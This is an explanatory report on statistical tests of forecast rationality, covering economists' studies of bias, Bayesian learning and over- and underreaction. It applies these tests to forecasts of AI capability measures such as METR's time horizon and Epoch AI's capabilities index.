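To calculate the Coibion–Gorodnichenko slope, we multiply each revision's difference from the average revision of 4 by the matching error's difference from the average error of 3. The six products add up to 20. The squared differences of the revisions from their average add up to 40, so the slope is 20/40 = 0.5. For each extra point she raised a forecast, it was still another half point too low. This looks like underreaction, although with only six observations the slope is not quite significant at the usual 5% level.

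A perfectly rational forecaster could produce a table like this if, as in the earlier example, she couldn't yet tell a slow trend in AI progress from a fast one, and the fast one turned out to be correct. Where the two trends lead to very different scores, she would revise her forecasts more and still miss by more, so both the slope and the mean error would be positive.

### What the tests take for granted

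*Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) explains that failing these tests shows irrationality only if two conditions hold. The forecaster must want to minimise her average squared error, which means publishing her expected value. She must also know the true model of what she is forecasting, including the value of every parameter.

Forecasters with asymmetric loss don't meet the condition of minimizing squared error, and neither do those who publish the median of a skewed distribution, as many AI forecasters do. Nobody meets the condition of knowing the true model. Zarnowitz had already warned in 1983 that researchers could mistake the effects of deficient knowledge for irrationality. The objection had limited influence because early work used simple models, in which a Bayesian learns the parameters too quickly for learning to explain errors that persist for decades.

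### Bayesian learners with the same errors

Farmer and colleagues studied the professional panel's average forecast of the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills from 1981 to 2019. They also studied the growth forecasts published from 1976 to 2019 by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic projections for the US Congress.

The panel's forecasts of the bill rate were too high on average, by 0.18 percentage points one quarter ahead and 0.70 points four quarters ahead. Its errors tended to repeat, with a coefficient of 0.30 at one quarter. It also seemed to underreact. The Coibion–Gorodnichenko slope was 0.62 at three quarters, so for each extra point the panel added to its forecast, the outcome was typically 0.62 points higher relative to the new forecast.

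The CBO's growth forecasts had no statistically significant mean error, but its forecasts for distant years were nearly useless for telling good years from bad ones. The Mincer–Zarnowitz slope fell from 0.94 one year ahead to 0.03 three years ahead and −0.43 five years ahead. At four years, the Coibion–Gorodnichenko slope was −1.63, which suggests strong overreaction.

To see whether learning could explain the interest-rate errors, Farmer and colleagues simulated forecasters who treat the rate as the sum of a permanent part μ and a temporary part x:

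rateₜ = μₜ + xₜ

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + permanent shock

xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + temporary shock.

ρ determines how slowly temporary shocks fade, and γ is the share of the shocks' variance that is permanent. If the forecasters knew both parameters and could tell the permanent part, μₜ, from the temporary part, xₜ, their forecast for h quarters ahead would be μₜ + ρʰxₜ. Half of a temporary shock disappears in about eight months if ρ = 0.76, and in more than three years if ρ = 0.95.

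The simulated forecasters do not know these parameters. They start in 1951, just after the Federal Reserve stopped holding short-term rates down for the Treasury, and apply Bayes' rule to the actual bill rate as it comes in. At first they believe ρ is around 0.76 (standard deviation 0.07) and γ is around 0.09 (standard deviation 0.08), so they expect most changes in interest rates to be temporary, but they are not very sure. This table compares their forecasts three quarters ahead with the panel's.

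| Test | Known true model | Professional panel | Bayesian learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error, percentage points | 0 | −0.52 | −0.40 |
| Error autocorrelation | 0 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Mincer–Zarnowitz slope | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Coibion–Gorodnichenko slope | 0 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

The simulated forecasters make the same mistakes as the panel because they predict that interest rates will soon return to roughly their average over the last few years. When the Federal Reserve cut rates in 1985–87, 1991–93 and 2001–03, both real and simulated forecasters kept predicting that rates would rise again, so their forecasts were too high each time.

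This match is a little suspect because Farmer and colleagues searched for the starting beliefs that best reproduced the panel's errors. But they could adjust only four numbers, and they had to fit six sets of regression coefficients, each at several horizons. The resulting beliefs also seem reasonable for 1951. The United States had spent most of its history on a gold or silver standard, and the yield on long-term British government bonds had never risen above 6% since records began in 1727. Nothing in that history resembled the long rise in rates that followed, or the long fall after the early 1980s.

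Farmer and colleagues also tried much vaguer starting beliefs. The mean error at four quarters shrank from −0.51 to −0.35 and was no longer statistically significant, so the match depends partly on the beliefs they chose. But the vaguer beliefs didn't make the forecasts more accurate overall. A forecaster in 1951 would have gained almost nothing by starting with them, so it is hard to call the original beliefs unreasonable.

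A similar model of economic growth fits less well. Its simulated forecasters reproduce the decline in the CBO's Mincer–Zarnowitz slope, with a slope of −0.38 at four years compared with the CBO's −0.42. But their two-year forecasts are too high by an average of 1.65 percentage points, compared with 0.27 for the CBO. Learning therefore explains the interest-rate errors better than the growth errors.

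### Starting on the wrong side of the truth

Nobody knows the true process behind interest rates, so the simulated forecasters might have failed only because their model was wrong. To rule this out, Farmer and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo experiment. For each case, they generated 500 random histories of 275 quarters from a process whose parameters they had set. The forecasters always had the right model and updated by Bayes' rule, but they started with different beliefs about how long changes in the rate would last.

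| Starting belief about persistence | Error autocorrelation, one quarter ahead | Coibion–Gorodnichenko slope, three quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on the truth | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Too low | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Too high | −0.34 | −0.53 |

In the "too low" case, the true values were 0.95 for ρ and 0.30 for γ, but the forecasters thought the most likely values were 0.40 and 0.05, and they appeared to underreact to news. In the "too high" case, the true values were 0.10 and 0.01, but the forecasters started with beliefs centred on 0.95 and 0.30, and they appeared to overreact. A researcher who saw only the regressions might attribute a different psychological fault to each group, although both groups reasoned perfectly.

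The forecasters who started too low were still far from the truth after almost 70 years. Quarterly changes in the rate carry little information about its long-run behaviour. A change that lasts longer than expected could also mean either that temporary shocks fade slowly or that more of the shocks are permanent. Even when Farmer and colleagues almost eliminated permanent shocks and told the forecasters so, learning ρ took decades. Learning would take even longer if the true parameters changed occasionally.

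These forecasters can't fix the problem by studying their own past errors, because they have already used the same data to update their beliefs. At every date, they expect their future errors to show no pattern.

This limits what the five regressions can show about AI forecasts. A positive Coibion–Gorodnichenko slope may mean only that the forecaster's initial estimate was too high or too low. Augenblick and Rabin's test of movement in probabilities is better at distinguishing bias from learning, since in their simulations it rarely flagged forecasters who updated perfectly from a bad starting point.

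Learning is a much weaker excuse for forecast errors where information accumulates quickly. Farmer and colleagues mention the daily and yearly weather cycles, which repeat so often that any Bayesian soon learns them. AI forecasters judging in 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last faced a problem more like forecasting interest rates, and they had only a year or so of data.

### Would a correction have helped at the time?

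These regressions give the critic an unfair advantage. A researcher who fits one of them to forty years of data uses results from the thirty-ninth year to judge a forecast made in the tenth. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, therefore propose counting evidence against rationality only if someone could have used the alleged bias to improve the forecasts at the time.

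Eva and Winkler, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, applied this criterion to many of the published tests. They used the first 40 quarters of each series to estimate the bias, corrected the next forecast, and then repeated the estimate each quarter with only the data available by then. They measured the benefit as

gain = (squared errors of original forecasts − squared errors of corrected forecasts) / squared errors of original forecasts,

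with each sum running over the whole evaluation period. A gain of 0.10 means that the correction reduced squared errors by 10%. They also simulated 10,000 series with unpredictable errors to see how large a gain could arise by luck.

Most corrections made the forecasts worse. Correcting the professional panel's average forecasts three quarters ahead with the Coibion–Gorodnichenko regression would have raised squared errors by 12% for real growth and 25% for unemployment. In 2020, for example, forecasters cut their growth forecasts when the pandemic began. Because the correction adjusts for underreaction, it cut them further, just before the economy rebounded.

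Adding back the past mean error did no better on economic variables. It reduced squared errors for only one of the twelve, industrial production, and by less than 1%. The main exception was interest rates. Professional forecasters had overpredicted them for so long that the correction lowered squared errors for every rate tested. The reduction was 6% for the Federal Reserve's main policy rate, 30% for ten-year Treasury bonds and 40% for lower-rated corporate bonds.

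By this criterion, the mean error in interest-rate forecasts was a bias, since a simple rule available at the time would have reduced it. But the forecasts provide less independent evidence than they seem to, because they start in the 1980s and cover one long decline in rates. Any rule that lowered the forecasts would have done well. Before the early 1980s, the Bayesian learners in Farmer and colleagues' simulation underestimated how far rates would rise. A correction based on those errors would have raised their forecasts just as rates began to fall. Eva and Winkler say that the bias in interest-rate forecasts may come from rigid prior beliefs about the long run.

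If the stricter test doesn't detect a bias, that doesn't prove the forecaster is rational either. Even when a bias is real and stable, a test that uses only past data is less likely to detect it than a regression on the whole sample. Eva and Winkler think it more likely that the test fails because the biases change over time or depend on the state of the economy. Besides estimating her past bias, a forecaster would then have to predict what it will be next.

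### The behavioural explanation

Some economists think forecasters do misread news. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the Coibion–Gorodnichenko regression on individual forecasters as well as on averages. Individuals typically overreacted, while the average forecast underreacted. They explain the overreaction with diagnostic expectations, a theory that people give too much weight to outcomes that recent news has made more likely.

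The average forecast can underreact even when every forecaster overreacts. Suppose each forecaster sees a piece of news with her own random error, and these errors vary as much as the news itself. Under Bayes' rule, she should move her forecast by half of what she sees. If every forecaster moves by 70% instead, each overreacts, and the Coibion–Gorodnichenko slope for individuals is −0.29. Averaging many forecasts cancels the random errors, so the average moves by only 70% of the true news, which is too little, and its slope is +0.43. If everyone used the correct weight of one half, the slope would be zero for individuals and +1 for the average.

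A slow-moving average forecast is therefore poor evidence of how individual forecasters respond to new information. The median answer in a survey of AI researchers could likewise respond too slowly to new results even if every researcher responded rationally, or too strongly, to the results she had seen.

Learning and diagnostic expectations are partly compatible. Farmer and colleagues offer learning as a reason why average forecasts underreact, and they accept that individual forecasts could also overreact. The two sides barely disagree about interest rates, because Bordalo and colleagues did not find individual overreaction there. They mainly disagree about individual forecasts of other economic variables.

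Even the regression result can be interpreted in more than one way. Clements reports an objection from the economist Jeffrey Fuhrer, who thinks individuals underreact. Fuhrer finds that the level of a person's forecast predicts her error, but the revision does not. If so, a negative slope need not mean that she overreacted to the latest news.

Eva and Winkler corrected individual forecasts for overreaction. This reduced squared errors by 2% for real growth, with most of the gain coming after the pandemic began, but increased them by 11% for unemployment.

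Another fault was much more consistent. Forecasters who had recently been above the group average tended to be too high again, and those who had been below it tended to be too low. Correcting for this improved forecasts of every variable in the professional surveys, by between 1% and 21%. Households did much worse, and the same kind of correction removed 80% or more of the squared error in their individual inflation forecasts.

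Slow learning about the economy can't easily explain this, because a forecaster can see the earlier group averages and learn fairly quickly that they tend to be more accurate than her own forecasts. The cause may still be an incentive rather than a misjudgement. Eva and Winkler suggest that some professionals may depart from their best forecast to stand out. Whatever the cause, the fault matters in practice. When Clements corrected the forecasts of 50 frequent panelists using only their own earlier records, much of the evidence for lasting differences in accuracy between them disappeared.

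### What would decide between them

Errors caused by a bad starting belief should shrink as data accumulate, fastest where the process is simple and repeats often, whereas errors caused by a habit of mind should persist even there. If professionals overreact to news about a quantity that has behaved the same way for fifty years, ignorance of the process is a poor explanation.

The direction of the errors is of limited help in telling bias from learning, because learning can produce underreaction or overreaction, depending on the forecaster's starting belief. A researcher who chooses that belief after seeing the errors can explain almost any pattern as learning. The learning explanation becomes testable if forecasters record in advance their beliefs about the process they are forecasting, including how uncertain they are. A researcher can then work out how a Bayesian with those beliefs would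 have revised the forecasts and compare that with the actual revisions.

In *Measuring Biases in Expectation Formation*, Kučinskas and Peters measure how forecast errors respond over time to a piece of news, which doesn't require knowing the true process. They find that individual forecasts, as well as the average, underreact to inflation news, contrary to the general pattern Bordalo and colleagues report. The method describes the errors in more detail than a single slope does. But a Bayesian with a bad starting belief would also make errors that last for some time after the news, so lasting errors don't by themselves show that a forecaster reasoned badly.

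The most direct solution is to tell people exactly how a process works, which an experimenter can do in a laboratory. The experimenter can then show them new data and compare their forecasts with the correct answer. If they still overreact, uncertainty about the process can't be the reason.

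## Errors measured against a cycle or a moving benchmark

Outside a laboratory, economists have to extract more information from the forecast record. They can sort errors by phase of the business cycle, because an average error near zero may hide large errors with opposite signs. They can also compare each forecast with a mechanical one made from the data available that day, which avoids blaming forecasters for missing what the data could not yet show.

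### Recessions, recoveries and expansions

Dovern and Jannsen (2015), in *Systematic Errors in Growth Expectations over the Business Cycle*, sorted growth forecasts for 19 advanced economies by phase of the business cycle. Every month, the firm Consensus Economics asks professional forecasters how much each economy will grow this year and next, so each calendar year has 24 monthly average forecasts. Dovern and Jannsen compared 10,677 of these averages, for the years 1990 to 2013, with the first official growth figures. They called a year a recession if output fell, a recovery if output did not fall and the previous year was a recession, and an expansion otherwise.

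| Type of year | Country-years | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 340 | −0.1 |
| Recession | 74 | −2.1 |
| Recovery | 39 | +0.5 |
| All years | 453 | −0.4 |

Overall, the forecasters expected too much growth. Recession years make up 16% of the total but account for almost all of the average error. Forecasts for these years were 3 to 4 points too high shortly before the recession began. Forecasters cut them most between 6 and 12 months after it began, but a year in, the forecasts were still about 1.5 points too high. After deep recessions, forecasters expected too little growth, even a year into the recovery.

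Dovern and Jannsen call these "systematic errors". They reserve the word "bias" for the average error over all phases, because a forecaster can be wrong in every phase and still be making the best possible forecast. Suppose there is a chance p of a recession that nobody can predict, and a recession changes growth by Δ points, where Δ is negative. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is

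forecast = normal growth + pΔ.

Suppose a recession has probability p and would lower growth by Δ. A forecast of mean growth will be too low by pΔ if no recession comes and too high by (1 − p)Δ if one does. The US economy was in recession in about 14% of quarters between 1950 and 2014. If p is 14% and Δ is 3 points (an invented figure), the forecaster should publish a number 0.42 points below normal growth. Her forecasts will be 0.42 points too low in ordinary times and 2.58 points too high in recessions, and these errors average zero.

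A forecaster might instead ignore recessions, perhaps because her clients judge her only on ordinary years. Her errors would be zero in ordinary times and −3 points in recessions, for an average of −0.42. At horizons of up to a year, the record of the 19 countries looks more like hers, since the errors in expansions are indistinguishable from zero. At longer horizons, forecasts for expansions were also slightly too high, which neither version of the model explains. Earlier research on the US Federal Reserve's staff forecasts, which Dovern and Jannsen cite, found the first pattern, in which growth forecasts were too high in recessions and too low in expansions, and the errors cancelled out. An AI forecaster who gives a date "assuming no war, crash or moratorium" resembles the forecaster who ignores recessions. Her dates will be too early on average, even if they are accurate when nothing goes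 wrong.

The table is even weaker evidence about rationality than the model suggests, because the outcome itself determines the phase. A year counts as a recession year only if growth turned out negative. Similarly, a forecaster should predict 3.5 for the roll of a fair die. If a critic later sorts the rolls by outcome, the average error will be −2 on rolls of 1 and 2 and +2 on rolls of 5 and 6, but no correction would have improved the forecast before the roll.

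A rational forecaster's errors should average zero only within groups that she could have identified when she made the forecast. A fair test across the business cycle would therefore group forecasts by something known at the time, such as whether the latest published growth figure was negative. Dovern and Jannsen record whether a recession had already begun when each forecast was made, but they date its start from the most recent data, which forecasters did not have. The errors that persist months into a recession are their study's best evidence that forecasters adjust slowly, but these errors may still come from late and unreliable statistics. Dovern and Jannsen think the gradual revisions fit theories in which forecasters have imperfect information.

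They also checked whether slow learning could explain the over-optimism. If a country's trend growth falls and forecasters take years to notice, their forecasts for distant years will be too high. Long-range forecasts were more over-optimistic in countries whose trend growth had fallen more. But the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant in expansion years, when a mistaken belief about the trend should matter just as much.

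### A machine forecast as the benchmark

The dynamic benchmark avoids sorting by hindsight because it never uses later data. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022), in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, built one for three US surveys: the professional panel, a survey of financial firms and executives, and a survey of households. Each quarter from the mid-1990s to 2018, they had an algorithm forecast growth and inflation over the next year, in four steps:

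1. Collect only what a respondent could have known before the survey deadline. This includes her own forecast, past survey results, and about 70 predictors condensed from hundreds of economic and financial series.
2. Fit a regression to a window of 24 to 60 past quarters. A penalty on large weights usually shrinks most of them to zero.
3. Try different penalties and window lengths on the 12 to 28 most recent quarters with known outcomes, and keep the combination with the smallest errors.
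4. Forecast the coming year, store the result, move forward one quarter and start again.

The regression has the form

machine forecast = a + b × survey forecast + weights × public data.

Bianchi and colleagues define a belief distortion as the survey forecast minus a machine forecast. The machine forecast is the sum of a constant a, the survey forecast multiplied by b, and weighted public data. If respondents use public information well, a and the weights on public data are zero, b is 1, and the two forecasts are the same. The algorithm changes the survey forecast only if doing so would have improved recent forecasts.

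Suppose the survey predicts growth of 3.0%, the machine predicts 2.4%, and growth turns out to be 2.8%. The distortion is the survey forecast minus the machine forecast, or +0.6 points, even though the survey was closer to the actual figure. One quarter is too little evidence to judge the benchmark, so Bianchi and colleagues use its squared errors over at least 84 quarters.

The algorithm's squared errors were 15% smaller than the median professional's for inflation and 12% smaller for growth. For inflation, they were also 38% smaller than the median household's. Between 2010 and 2018, the median professional's growth forecast was on average 0.88 percentage points above the algorithm's, a large gap when growth was only a little over 2% a year. The biggest fault was relying too much on judgement. The median professional forecast's average weight in the algorithm was 0.40 for inflation and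 0.45 for growth, far below the weight of 1 that would indicate good use of public data.

In the recession of 2007–09, the machine's forecasts were as bad as the professionals'. The machine could switch to a recession forecast when long-term interest rates fell close to or below short-term ones, a warning sign that economists already trusted by the mid-1990s. The switch worked before the 2001 recession but not before the 2007–09 one. Bianchi and colleagues did not use measures of credit risk as a trigger because research before 2007 had found them comparatively weak, although they now look like obvious predictors of the financial crisis. They therefore attribute the forecasters' large errors in that recession mostly to bad luck, whereas a test using the whole history would have classified those errors as bias.

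This benchmark also allows for slow learning. If detecting a process takes decades of data, as in the simulations by Farmer and colleagues, the algorithm needs those data too. The benchmark seems fairer than knowledge of the true model, though still demanding. The researchers designed the algorithm with modern methods after trying several alternatives, so their choice of method may still reflect a little hindsight. They also decline to test whether the differences in accuracy are statistically significant, arguing that an unbiased forecaster should use the more accurate method regardless. Luck is harder to rule out where the gains are modest, as they are over professional forecasts.

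Eva and Winkler found that simple corrections for past errors usually made forecasts worse. This is compatible with the results of Bianchi and colleagues, whose machine-learning model could use many more variables. When they gave the model the latest revision of the average forecast, the variable in the Coibion–Gorodnichenko test, they found that the revision barely helped predict errors in real time.

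### Errors that come and go

A bias can also disappear before anyone uses it. Croushore (2012) shows in *Forecast Bias in Two Dimensions* that the median one-year forecasts in the US professional panel had no significant average error for growth or inflation from 1971 to 2008. Yet several economists who tested the inflation forecasts in the early 1980s found a significant error. Many took this as evidence against rational expectations at the time, but the result disappeared with more years of data.

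The size of the error depends on which version of the outcome data is used, as well as on the period, because statisticians keep revising old data. The average growth error was −0.43 points against the first official figures and −0.14 against the figures of July 2010.

Croushore also tried to correct the forecasts in real time. Adding back the past average error each quarter raised the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error size, from 1.61 to 1.81 points for growth and from 0.91 to 1.18 for inflation. A more cautious rule applied half the correction, and only when the error over the previous ten years was statistically significant. This lowered the inflation error to 0.84, but the improvement was not significant at the 5% level.

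If many short periods are tested separately, some will look biased by chance. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2016) developed tests for unstable conditions that account for this. Their fluctuation test measures errors in every window of, say, five years and compares the most extreme result with a threshold adjusted for testing many windows. They found more evidence against rationality in Federal Reserve and private forecasts than earlier research had. When Croushore applied the fluctuation test, inflation forecasts failed with both five-year and ten-year windows, while growth forecasts failed only with five-year windows. The test can show that errors were one-sided for a while, but not that anyone could have noticed in time to correct them.

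Other researchers look for structural breaks, meaning dates at which the coefficients of a regression change. Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, ran the Coibion–Gorodnichenko regression separately for 24 professionals who forecast US inflation between 1969 and 2014, and found that the coefficients shifted over time. They argue that such shifts shouldn't come from a fixed habit of overreacting or from rational forecasts of a process whose rules never change. They also show that fully informed rational forecasters can produce a positive slope, the usual sign of underreaction, if the economy switches between two states that each tend to last. The slope is negative if the economy tends to switch back quickly.

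Stillwagon has since tested the professional panel's inflation forecasts for 1969 to 2016, according to a summary in the newsletter *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026). Over the whole period, the average forecast seems to underreact to news, but once the regression allows for breaks, this holds only after 1999. In the earlier periods, revisions do not significantly predict errors, although the average error shifts from one period to the next. Individual forecasters overreact in every period. According to the newsletter, these results reverse both full-sample conclusions, but that is clear only for the average forecast. For individuals, the newsletter also gives overreaction as Bordalo and colleagues' original full-sample finding.

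A second study of average inflation forecasts from the same survey finds the underreaction at the other end of the sample. In *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Tabor describes work with Frydman covering 1970 to 2021. The slope was 1.12 in the 1970s, just short of significance, and 0.07 from 1980 to 2019. When they used a statistical procedure to find the break dates, the slope was significantly positive only from mid-1972 to early 1974. Tabor and Stillwagon both collaborate with Frydman, and both favour the explanation that the economy changes in ways nobody can foresee. They used different methods to find the breaks, and the dates evidently depend a lot on the method.

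These results make a permanent fault of judgement a less plausible explanation for errors in the average forecast, but they don't establish that forecasters were learning rationally. A regression with enough breaks can describe any record as a series of separate episodes, each with its own unforeseeable cause. Economists have half a century of quarterly data in which to look for breaks. Data on AI capabilities are so limited that two breaks would leave very little in each period.

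### An extrapolation benchmark for AI

The simplest mechanical forecast of AI progress is a straight line through past results. METR's time horizon suits this method because it has grown roughly exponentially, so its logarithm follows something close to a line. The natural unit for errors is the doubling:

error in doublings = log₂(outcome / forecast).

In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They estimated that the horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and added that growth might have accelerated in 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. With a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, the forecast for 5 February 2026 is

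60 × 2^(346/207) ≈ 190 minutes.

On that day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR now estimates at 11 hours 59 minutes. This was about 1.9 doublings above the forecast. A four-month doubling time would have given a forecast of about seven hours and an error of about 0.75 doublings.

| Model | Seven-month forecast | Four-month forecast | METR's value | Errors, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
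| GPT-5, August 2025 | 104 min | 152 min | 214 min | 1.0 and 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 150 min | 283 min | 320 min | 1.1 and 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 191 min | 428 min | 719 min | 1.9 and 0.75 |

Forecasters could have used the faster rate as early as April 2025, when *AI 2027* gave a doubling time of about four months for the period since 2024. But choosing it over seven months would have meant trusting about one year of data over about six. The doubling time of 89 days since 2024 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) would have been unfair to use, because METR estimated it partly from models released during 2025. It leads to a forecast of almost 15 hours for Opus 4.6, which is slightly too high. The same table gives 131 days since 2023 and 196 days since 2019, so the estimate depends heavily on the starting year.

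A dynamic benchmark needs a rule for choosing how many years of past results to extrapolate from. Following Bianchi and colleagues, a researcher could fit lines to the last one, two and four years of results at each date, check which line would have best predicted the results of the latest few models, and extrapolate from that one. Unlike the economists, she would have only a handful of leading models for the check, so chance variation might determine the choice, and averaging the three forecasts may be safer.

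Suppose a forecaster predicted in early 2025 that the best horizon would be four hours by 5 February 2026. Her forecast was about 1.6 doublings too low. It was a third of a doubling above the seven-month benchmark, so she was slightly optimistic by that standard, and the benchmark was even further below the actual horizon. Her forecast was 0.8 doublings below the four-month benchmark, which makes her look far too cautious. Researchers can compare real panel forecasts of METR's horizon in the same way, but to call one biased, they must justify the benchmark as well as show a large error.

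The measurements are also very uncertain. METR first estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The lower bound of 6 hours is still 0.9 doublings above the seven-month forecast, but slightly below the four-month one. The result is good evidence against a steady seven-month doubling time, but weak evidence for one shorter than four months. The starting value of 60 minutes is uncertain too. A benchmark that follows the best model also uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which is likely to be too high.

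METR's values, like economic statistics, are revised after publication. METR first put GPT-5 at 137 minutes, then at 214 minutes when it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. This raised the error of the seven-month forecast from 0.4 doublings to 1.0 for the same model. A correction in March 2026 then lowered recent values by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, which is why the figure for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12. The values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 in the table predate that correction. A careful test would keep every published version, build each benchmark from the version available at the time, and report errors against both the first and the latest measurement.

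Epoch AI's capabilities index gives a second benchmark, which combines results from many tests into one score and so doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Epoch AI found this break using data up to December 2025, so a forecaster in the summer of 2024 can't be blamed for not knowing about it.

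It would have been hard to confirm even in 2025. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024. Eight months later, the slow rate implied a best score of about 148 and the fast rate about 152. GPT-5 scored 150, halfway between them, which fits Todd's account of why he forecast the midpoint. Over the next 13 months, the slow rate implied a rise to about 159 and the fast rate to about 166. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Anyone who still forecast the midpoint after that would need a better reason than not knowing which trend was right.

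### Dating an AI boom without hindsight

The cyclical test needs phases, and AI has at least two possible kinds of cycle. Funding and interest have alternated between booms and "AI winters". These swings last years or decades, so the field's history contains only a few. Companies also release their best models in waves, and the best measured score can jump overnight. The technology is almost the same on 4 February 2026 as on 5 February 2026, but Opus 4.6 counts only toward a forecast for the second date. Averaging the best score over a quarter, or asking when a threshold will be passed, makes the exact release day less important.

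Defining a boom by fast progress is an obvious mistake. A critic who calls 2024–26 a boom because capabilities grew unexpectedly quickly will find that forecasts for those years were too low, just as the growth forecasts for recessions that Dovern and Jannsen studied had to be too high. Splitting forecasts at the break Epoch AI dates to April 2024 would have the same effect.

A better rule uses information from the forecast date. A researcher might call a quarter a boom if spending on AI data centres in the latest four published quarters was at least 30% higher than in the four before. The 30% is arbitrary, but she would have to fix it before looking at any errors and apply it to the figures as first published. She could then estimate

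error = α + δ × boom + u,

where "boom" is 1 if the rule indicated a boom when the forecaster made the forecast and 0 otherwise. Rational forecasters who know the process should have α = 0 and δ = 0. If δ is positive, they expected too little progress from forecasts made in booms, and a reader could have seen at the time that a boom was under way.

A positive δ would still not prove bias if the data contained only one boom, because forecasters who had never seen such a boom could not have learned how much it would speed up progress. Dovern and Jannsen had 45 recessions, though many countries shared the one after the financial crisis. AI has one worldwide frontier, so a thousand questions from a single boom amount to little more than one observation. The real-time correction is again a better standard, but estimating δ from earlier booms and checking whether it improves forecasts in the next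 one will require waiting for another AI boom.

### When the benchmark saturates

A test saturates when the best systems come close to its maximum score, and it then stops showing how fast they improve. If scores go from 60% to 75% to 90%, a straight line predicts 105%. An algorithm that refits the line every quarter will estimate slower progress as scores level off, and will then forecast too little progress on the next, harder test. A critic may mistake the saturation for the start of an AI winter.

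Converting scores to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), partly corrects for the way errors shrink near the ceiling. On that scale, a forecast of 88% for a result of 95% is about as large an error as a forecast of 50% for a result of 73%. Log-odds are undefined at 100%, and faulty questions can make the highest achievable score lower than that.

METR's horizon has no maximum in principle, but METR has few very long tasks. It can tell that a model handles most of them but not how much longer a task the model could complete, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extended to 98 hours. In May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It reported the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March, only as at least 16 hours. The seven-month forecast from the 60-minute start was about 3.8 hours for the end of March 2026, so its error was at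 least 2.1 doublings. The error of the four-month forecast was at least 0.7 doublings.

Entering 16 hours as an exact value would make the average error too small, while leaving the model out would remove the largest error in the series. A researcher can still count the result among the outcomes above forecast, or fit a statistical model that treats 16 hours as a lower limit. She also needs to decide in advance when to stop using a test, because if she decides after seeing the errors, she can pick the stopping point that gives the result she wants.

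An index such as Epoch AI's can outlast any single test because overlapping results on easier and harder tests link their scales. But adding new results slightly changes old scores. Epoch AI gave o1 142.3 points in one edition and 142.7 in a later one, so a forecast of the index also needs to specify an edition or a rule for converting between editions.

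## Experiments on over- and underreaction to news

Participants in laboratory experiments know how often each piece of evidence appears under each hypothesis, so Bayes' rule gives a single correct answer. Their errors can't be explained by not knowing the model, although they may still find the arithmetic hard.

### Judging a firm and forecasting its next result

People react too little to evidence in many laboratory experiments, while studies of forecasts more often find that they react too much. Fan, Liang and Peng (2026), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, tested whether the type of question explains the difference. The figures here come from their 2024 discussion paper.

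The experiment included 279 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform. In each round, a computer drew a firm from a pool of 20, and participants knew how many were good and how many bad. Monthly growth averaged 100 for a good firm and 0 for a bad one, with random variation whose size participants also knew. The instructions stressed that one month's luck had no effect on the next. Only people who answered every comprehension question correctly could continue.

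Participants saw a firm's growth for one month. In one part of the experiment they gave the probability that the firm was good, and in another they forecast its growth for the next month. The two answers should be the same number. If the firm has a 60% chance of being good, its expected growth is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60.

Suppose half the firms are good, growth has a standard deviation of 100, and a participant sees growth of 90. That result is about 1.5 (e^0.4) times as likely for a good firm as for a bad one, so both answers should move from 50 to 60.

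Averaged over all rounds, the correct answer was 23.3 points from the starting value. Given the same evidence, the same participants moved their judgements of the firm by 14.3 points, about 40% too little, and their forecasts by 32.7 points, about 40% too much.

The evidence that forecasts move further than judgements is stronger than the evidence that forecasts overreact. When Fan and colleagues excluded answers outside 0 to 100 and answers that moved in the wrong direction, forecasts no longer overreacted on average, but they still moved further than judgements. In a version where participants saw only whether the share price rose or fell, forecasts and judgements both moved too little.

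Few participants seem to have made their forecasts by first judging the firm and then converting that judgement into expected growth. Another 100 people could see their own judgement on the screen while forecasting, yet they moved the judgement by 10.1 points and the forecast by 29.8. Many answers instead match one of three shortcuts. The second column of this table shows the answer each shortcut gives in the example above, where the correct answer is 60.

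| Shortcut | Answer in the example | Share of judgements | Share of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the starting value | 50 | 29.7% | 21.9% |
| Assume the firm is certainly of the likelier type | 100 | 2.6% | 20.3% |
| Repeat the latest growth figure | 90 | 3.2% | 11.9% |

All three shortcuts ignore how noisy the evidence is. For each extra point in the standard deviation of growth, a Bayesian would have moved her answer 0.43 points less. Participants moved their judgements 0.16 points less and their forecasts only 0.02 points less. A forecaster of AI progress would make a similar mistake by giving a score from a small, noisy test as much weight as one from a large, precise test.

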